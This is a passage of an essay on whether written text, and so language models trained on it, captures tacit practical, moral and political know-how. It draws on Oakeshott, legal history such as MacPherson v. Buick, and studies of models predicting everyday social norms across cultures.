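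If newer models greatly raised the success rate among similar beginners, lack of hands-on training could not have been the main obstacle in 2025. A repeat in which models again made little difference would be harder to interpret, because the models might still lack the know-how, the beginners might still fail to get it from them, or words might not be enough.

More groups would make the trial more informative. In one, an experienced virologist could advise beginners by typed messages alone. In another, the virologist could stand beside them and demonstrate. In a third, the virologist could write the questions to the model and pass on its replies without correcting them.

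| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| An expert's typed advice helps much more than a model's | Words can convey the know-how, but the model lacks it or fails to offer it |
| A model helps much more when an expert writes the questions | The model has the know-how, but beginners cannot draw it out |
| Typed advice of either kind helps little, and an expert in the room helps a lot | People need to see the skill, or have someone correct them as they practise it |

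Each group would have to be larger than those in the first trial. With the usual two-sided test, researchers would need about 320 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent in the share who finish all the core tasks. Testing only whether people can grow cells would be cheaper, because about 200 people per group would be enough to detect a difference between 55 and 69 per cent. That task still depends on touch and a trained eye.

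## Whether the written record holds moral and political practice

Oakeshott's argument was mainly about morals and politics, and cookery was only his illustration. Morals and politics have no agreed test of success. Someone who makes the wrong joke at a funeral may never find out, because the people she offended are probably too polite to tell her, whereas a beginner who looks after cells badly finds out within days because the cells die. In one respect, though, the written record is more promising for morals and politics than for laboratory work, because people scold, apologise, bargain and pass judgment largely in words.

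### Habit and ideals in "The Tower of Babel"

Oakeshott's 1948 essay contrasts two forms of moral life: acting from habit and consciously applying rules or ideals. The second form can be modest, as in following moral rules, or ambitious, as in pursuing ideals such as justice. Laursen (2013) explains in *Michael Oakeshott, Wendy Brown, and the Paradoxes of Anti-Moralism* that Oakeshott thought the ambitious version was the dangerous one.

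When a friend shows him some bad poems, a man with good habits finds something kind and true to say without thinking about principles, whereas a man devoted to honesty has to decide what honesty demands and may end up listing their faults. Oakeshott thought the pursuit of one ideal tends to crowd out the others: "in our eagerness to realize justice we come to forget charity". He also thought habit is more flexible than principle. Habits shift all the time, as languages do, without anyone deciding to change them, while someone who believes he has found the right principle sees no reason to give it up.

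Neither a morality of habit nor a morality of ideals exists on its own. In a passage reproduced on the Japanese blog *オークショット「バベルの塔」*, Oakeshott writes that the pursuit of ideals is "not, by itself, a possible form of morality at all". He complained that modern Europe had the balance wrong because it expected ideals to create conduct and left habit to criticise. He compared good conduct to writing a poem, since a poet does not know what he wants to say until he has said it. Likewise, a decent act does not translate an ideal into practice, because people arrive at the ideal later, by reflecting on what they and others have done.

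This is a reason to worry about text in particular, because ideals are already in words and a corpus can hold them more or less whole. It records habits only when the conduct itself involves writing or when somebody describes it. A learner who read mostly sermons and moral philosophy would mainly acquire the ideals, which Oakeshott trusted less than habits.

One need not share his preference, since slave-owners also had settled habits of conduct and many abolitionists argued from principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, on a fair reading of Oakeshott, experience and judgment can go wrong, just as rules can. The question here is whether a corpus contains people's moral habits, and one that did would contain bad habits as well as good ones.

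### Locke's Second Treatise as a postscript

Oakeshott made a parallel argument about politics. He used "ideology" to mean a set of abstract principles that people suppose were worked out before any political activity began. Gee and Webber (2013), in *Rationalism in Public Law*, apply his argument to lawyers who try to derive the British constitution from principles, and they describe his example of John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke's book argues that government rests on consent and that a ruler may not tax people without the agreement of their representatives. Readers in America and France took such principles as something to put into practice for the first time. Oakeshott replied that the book had "all the marks of a postscript", because he thought Locke had summarized the political habits of Englishmen, who had been voting on taxes in parliaments for centuries.

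That is right about taxation but less convincing about the rest of the book. Historians now think Locke wrote most of it in the early 1680s, when his patron Lord Shaftesbury was opposing the king. In it, Locke defended the people's right to resist a ruler who breaks their trust, which few Englishmen were in the habit of doing. When James II fled in 1688, Parliament preferred to declare that he had abdicated. So the *Second Treatise* partly abridges what people did and partly proposes something different.

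Gee and Webber also retell Oakeshott's story of a liberal who abhors censorship. One day he makes the practical judgment that somebody is saying something too dangerous to allow. He gives in to this judgment, feels like a traitor to his principle, and blames the world for it. Something close to this happened to John Milton. In *Areopagitica* (1644) he attacked the licensing of books before publication, but in 1651 the register of the London printers' company named him as the licenser of a government newspaper.

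A reader of only *Areopagitica* would hardly expect that entry in the register, but the register is also a text. Political writing includes minutes, dispatches, accounts and letters in which ministers justify exceptions to a principle. A corpus that includes them contains much of what the treatises abridge. Oakeshott himself allowed that an abridgment could be useful, since a caricature may bring out something in a face that people had missed. An abridgment is more useful, though, to readers who already know the practice it summarizes.

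### Codes, quarrels and novels

A school's code of conduct may require pupils to treat one another with respect, but the pupils must work out whether borrowing a pencil without asking is disrespectful. People settle such questions when they quarrel. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe their disputes and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. *Scruples* (Lourie et al., 2021) collects 32,000 of these anecdotes with the readers' verdicts. In a typical dispute, a passenger has refused to change seats for a family that wants to sit together. Readers want to know whether he paid extra for the seat, how old the child is, and how the parents asked. Nobody states how much each fact should count, but a patient reader of several thousand disputes could estimate it.

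In an advice column, the columnist usually states a norm, while the letter reveals others that its writer takes for granted. For example, a bride's question about whether she may leave her stepmother off the guest list presupposes that a wedding invitation can be an obligation, even though she doesn't say so.

Novelists can show what a norm depends on. In Jane Austen's *Emma* (1815), Emma makes a joke about how much Miss Bates talks, and Mr Knightley later tells her it was badly done. His complaint is more exact than a conduct book's rule that one should be kind to the unfortunate. He would have let the joke pass if Miss Bates had been rich, but she is poor and getting poorer, she has known Emma since infancy, and others will follow Emma's example. According to *Michael Oakeshott, Literary Culture and British Conservative Thought* (2013), readers accept any departure from fact in a story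 as long as the people in it behave believably. Writers with a message tend to fail that standard because they simplify. Even good novelists choose scenes for their interest, though, so a reader who learned about marriage from novels would greatly overestimate how often couples elope.

Oakeshott described practices as "footprints left behind by agents responding to their emergent situations". Callahan's *Winch on Following a Rule* quotes the phrase in defending Oakeshott against Peter Winch. It compares a rule inferred from people's conduct to a bird migration route drawn on a map that the birds never consulted. Forum verdicts and novels are footprints in this sense, and a reader who infers a rule from them may infer the wrong one.

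### From a mislabelled poison to a broken wheel

Critics called Oakeshott's account of tradition mystical. He answered that it was plain description and, as Gee and Webber note, offered the common law as an example. Common-law judges decide a dispute on its particular facts and publish their reasons, and later courts are expected to decide similar cases the same way. The collected judgments record a practice that has run for centuries.

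A series of cases in New York's highest court shows how a decision can guide later judges beyond the rule that came with it. In the nineteenth century, a maker who was careless usually owed nothing to anyone except the person who had bought from him. The court made an exception in 1852 for a dealer who had put belladonna, a poison, in a jar labelled as dandelion extract. The judges said that such a mistake put life in imminent danger. Other strangers then brought claims:

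| Year | What caused the harm | Did the maker have to answer to a stranger? |
|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Poison labelled as medicine | Yes |
| 1870 | The balance wheel of a circular saw | No |
| 1873 | A steam boiler | No |
| 1882 | A painter's scaffold | Yes |
| 1909 | A restaurant's coffee urn | Yes |
| 1916 | The wheel of a car | Yes |

In the last case, *MacPherson v. Buick*, a car's wooden wheel collapsed and threw the driver out. He had bought the car from a dealer, not from Buick. Buick's lawyers argued that the exception covered only things whose normal function is to injure or destroy, such as poisons and explosives. That was a reasonable statement of the rule, but it fitted only the belladonna case and not the coffee urn case. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the scaffold and urn cases might have extended the old exception, and that if so, "this court is committed to the extension".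 He then stated a broader rule that a maker must take care over anything reasonably certain to endanger life if badly made, when the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again.

A law student who had memorised the exception as Buick's lawyers stated it would have expected Buick to win, but a student who had read the decisions could have seen that judges had for some time been treating ordinary objects as dangerous. Cardozo's rule later summarised this practice, much as Oakeshott would have predicted.

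The decisions did not settle the matter by themselves, however. The cases about the saw and the boiler supported the opposite result, and the chief judge, who had access to the same cases, dissented. Judges also explain their decisions at length, so much of what guides later courts is stated, but lawyers have long accepted that these explanations are not all that guides them. In 1930 the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart argued that the principle of a case lies in the facts the judge treated as important together with the decision he reached on them, and that later courts may rightly follow a decision even when the judge gave bad reasons for it.

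Programs can find some of this pattern. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues trained a simple program on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which is not a common-law court but publishes its decisions in a similar form. The program correctly predicted whether the court had found a violation in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The judges' account of the facts was among its most useful evidence, but the court writes that account as part of the judgment, so the wording may reveal the result. A fairer test would use only what the parties filed before the court decided.

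### Predicting what people find appropriate

The idea that text carries attitudes its writers never meant to state predates chatbots. Aylin Caliskan and colleagues (2017) examined a program that represented each word by numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it in web pages. The names of flowers were closer to pleasant words than the names of insects were. First names common among white Americans were also closer to pleasant words than first names common among black Americans were. Hardly any of the pages can have been written to make that comparison. These associations are far from know-how, since a person can share a society's prejudices without knowing its table manners.

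*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could predict which everyday behaviour people find appropriate. The researchers combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or doing a jigsaw puzzle in a lift. 555 American participants each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked language models to estimate the average rating for every scenario, and measured how far each model's and each person's answers were from the average.

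| Model | Average error, in points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat when limited to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

These impressive figures make it hard to maintain that models learn only the manners that etiquette books describe. But the comparison was not quite equal, because the models had to predict the average rating while the people gave their own opinion. If half of all Americans would rate kissing at the cinema a 2 and the other half a 7, the average is 4.5. Everyone misses it by 2.5 points, including people who know that opinion is divided, while a model that answers 4.5 has no error. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are reporting a shared norm more than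 a personal taste. They also suggest giving people the same task as the models. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber had already shown how to do this in 2013, by paying people when their rating matched the one most others gave.

Strimling and colleagues attribute the models' success to learning from language alone, but their evidence does not establish this. All four models had been through post-training, and people's ratings of a model's answers concern what is appropriate more directly than most web pages do. Developers had also trained these models on images.

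### The mistakes that models share

The models tended to make errors on the same scenarios. People rated mumbling at the cinema 4 on average, perhaps because it is the considerate way to talk there, while every model rated it below 2. Every model also rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than people did. Three of the four models rated reading in church much too low, while GPT-5 rated it too high. The researchers think people took this to mean reading hymns and prayers. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60.

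A little of this agreement comes from the method. All the models are measured against the same human averages, and those averages are themselves slightly off because each rests on a few dozen ratings. With a typical error of 0.32 points in the averages, and errors of about one point in the models' estimates, this would produce a correlation of roughly

0.32² / 1² ≈ 0.1

The rest needs another explanation. Strimling and colleagues suspect that couples kiss at the cinema more often in stories than in life, which would be another case of reporting bias. They also suspect that people can learn some norms only through experience of the place. Either explanation would count against the written record. But the models may also share errors because their developers trained them in similar ways after pretraining, and the ratings cannot distinguish between these causes.

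### Norms that somebody has written down

Even perfect predictions would not show that the models had learned unstated norms, because somebody may have stated those norms in writing. Parents write on blogs that children shouldn't shout in church. Strimling and colleagues built their grid on a smaller grid of behaviours and situations, for which the psychologists Richard Price and Dennis Bouffard published average ratings in 1974. Those ratings may have been in the models' training data.

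Presumably nobody has written down how appropriate it is to do a jigsaw puzzle in a lift. But a model could work out an answer from things people have stated, such as that lifts are cramped and rides are short. That ability would be useful, and it would involve applying stated knowledge.

The rating task is some distance from practice. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that two people in conversation are thinking about what they are saying. Their sense of what is appropriate guides them automatically, as a habit does. When a researcher asks them for a rating from 0 to 9, they have to turn that habit into a statement, which moves them from Oakeshott's first form of moral life towards his second.

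### Manners in other countries

Strimling and colleagues tested only American norms and warn that models might do worse elsewhere. In 2025 Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues, several of them from the same team, reported a survey in which about 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday behaviours. Norms differed between societies, and over about twenty years they had become more permissive in general but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour.

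In *NormAd*, Abhinav Rao and colleagues (2025) gave models some 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries and asked whether the characters had behaved acceptably. The best models got less than 82 per cent right even when given the relevant norm, while people got more than 95 per cent. The models did better on English-speaking countries than on those of the global South. The researchers took the norms from an online guide to foreign etiquette, so they tested only norms that somebody had already stated.

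Iranians practise a ritual politeness called *taarof*. A taxi driver, for example, may tell a passenger that there is nothing to pay, and the passenger is supposed to insist on paying, several times if necessary. In *We Politely Insist*, Nikta Gohari Sadr and colleagues (2025) wrote 450 such scenes and had five language models play a part in them. Where *taarof* was called for, the models responded suitably in about 34 to 42 per cent of scenes, against 82 per cent for native speakers. They did better when addressed in Persian, so some of the difficulty lay in retrieving what they had already learned. Further training on examples also raised their scores considerably. The models were mostly from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the result illustrates that someone can describe *taarof* correctly and still fail to practise it.

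People may also judge a machine differently from a person who makes the same choice. In the dictator game, a standard economics experiment, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) compared how participants judged the possible divisions when a person made the choice and when a language model made it on someone's behalf. Participants chose the same division as the most appropriate in both cases, but on the whole they judged the model's choices more harshly. A model that perfectly predicted how people judge one another would therefore still be somewhat wrong about how they would judge the model.

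### Speed limits and actual speeds

Driving would be a more telling test, because people state one rule and follow another. According to the Department for Transport's figures for 2023, about 45 per cent of cars exceeded the 70 mph limit on British motorways when traffic was light enough for drivers to choose their speed. About 44 per cent exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads, but only about 10 per cent did on open single-carriageway roads with a limit of 60, presumably because of the bends. "People drive slightly over the limit" is therefore a poor summary of what they do.

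Asking a model for the national averages would prove little, because the government publishes them. Researchers could instead ask about particular stretches of road where sensors have recorded the traffic and nobody has written about it, such as a certain hill on a wet Tuesday evening, or the mile after a speed camera. The answers could follow three things:

| What the model's estimates match | Where it probably learned them |
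|---|---|
| The speed limit | The Highway Code and other official rules |
| What people say about drivers, such as "everyone does 80" | Opinions and complaints |
| The sensors, including how speeds vary with road and weather | Details that writers mentioned in passing |

The third kind of evidence does exist in text. Someone who writes that he arrived early for lunch because the sixty-five miles to his sister's house took only fifty minutes has incidentally recorded an average speed of 78 miles an hour. Researchers could test whether a model can use such remarks by training two copies, with every document that states how fast people really drive removed from the second copy's corpus. If the second copy's estimates were still close to the speeds measured by sensors, it would have learned how fast people drive from indirect evidence.

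A test should also distinguish what drivers do from what they accept. Someone who drives at 60 in the fast lane of a motorway, with an empty road ahead, is under the limit but will annoy everybody behind him. Someone who drives at 95 breaks both the law and the custom. Other drivers' reactions would be better evidence of the custom than an average speed.

An office would be easier to study than a road when testing whether text conveys the ability to act. A company's manual may tell staff to answer every letter within one working day, while in practice good staff let routine queries wait longer and answer a bereaved customer within the hour. One could give a model either the manual or the past correspondence, put it in charge of the inbox, and ask experienced staff to judge the result. This would measure how much of the practice was in the letters. It would not show whether a machine should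 copy the practice, since what people do in practice can include faults, such as speeding past schools.

### Whose practice people write down

All this assumes that someone wrote about the practice. The International Telecommunication Union estimated in 2025 that about 2.2 billion people were still offline, and many who are online read far more than they post. Somewhat under half of the pages in the largest public web archive are in English, although most of the world does not speak it. In *Which Humans?*, Mohammad Atari and colleagues (2023) gave an international values survey to one of OpenAI's models. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people (r = −0.70).

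People also write more when something has gone wrong. Two neighbours who have shared a drive amicably for thirty years leave no record of how they managed it. If they fall out over a hedge, there may be letters, a forum thread and eventually a judgment. Law reports are more selective still, because most parties settle, and the disputes that reach appeal tend to be ones that could go either way. A learner might therefore pick up very little about how neighbours avoid disputes, despite learning in detail how they argue.

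The political record has the opposite bias. Ministers and officials often prefer to telephone when they are doing something awkward, so the record may be least complete for the most delicate judgments.

People who could not write occasionally appear in the written record. Between 1318 and 1325 Jacques Fournier, a bishop in the Pyrenees, questioned the villagers of Montaillou about heresy, and his clerks took down what shepherds and widows told him about their friendships, love affairs and quarrels over cheese. Historians know more about daily life in that village than in almost any other of its time. But the villagers spoke Occitan, the clerks wrote in Latin, and everyone who testified had reason to fear the bishop.

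A developer can correct some of this by collecting more text in neglected languages or recording people's speech. More pages of the usual kind would not help, since they would come from the same people.

### One tradition and a pool of many

Oakeshott's defenders could grant that text contains a good deal of moral practice and still object that what a model learns from it is nobody's tradition. A person acquires a tradition by living in one. She learns manners from a particular family and politics from a particular parish council, among people who correct her. A corpus pools the habits of people who never shared a common life, such as Victorian clergymen, Brazilian teenagers and Californian programmers.

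If people in one town greet acquaintances with a kiss and people in another would be appalled by it, a model that averaged the two customs would recommend a half-hearted greeting that was wrong in both towns. But training does not reward averaging when the text reveals where it comes from. A model predicts a letter from the first town better if it uses the place name and the turns of phrase, just as Karvonen's chess model predicted moves better by estimating how good the players were. The *taarof* scores improved when the researchers switched to Persian, as one would expect if the model keeps the traditions distinct. When nothing indicates which tradition is wanted, a model has to fall back on a default, and Atari and colleagues' results suggest whose tradition that is likely to be.

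The objection is stronger when it concerns change over time. Laursen quotes the political theorist Neal Wood, who asked Oakeshott how anyone can tell what belongs to a tradition that is always changing. Oakeshott would answer that participants can tell, more or less, because other people respond to what they do today. A corpus ends on a certain date and includes a great deal from long before. Everyday norms shift noticeably within twenty years, so a model trained on a century of letters needs some way to distinguish current norms from outdated ones. It can do this partly by using dates and the remarks of writers who mock their grandparents' manners. It could also learn from its users' corrections, if its developers arranged for it to receive them.

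In one sense, reading cannot make someone a participant in a tradition. Gee and Webber stress that for Oakeshott, the people in a tradition have to choose between rival ways of carrying it on, and its past does not determine their choice. In 1916 a well-read outsider might have predicted that Buick would lose. But only the judges could commit the court, so the next injured driver could rely on their decision and not on the prediction.
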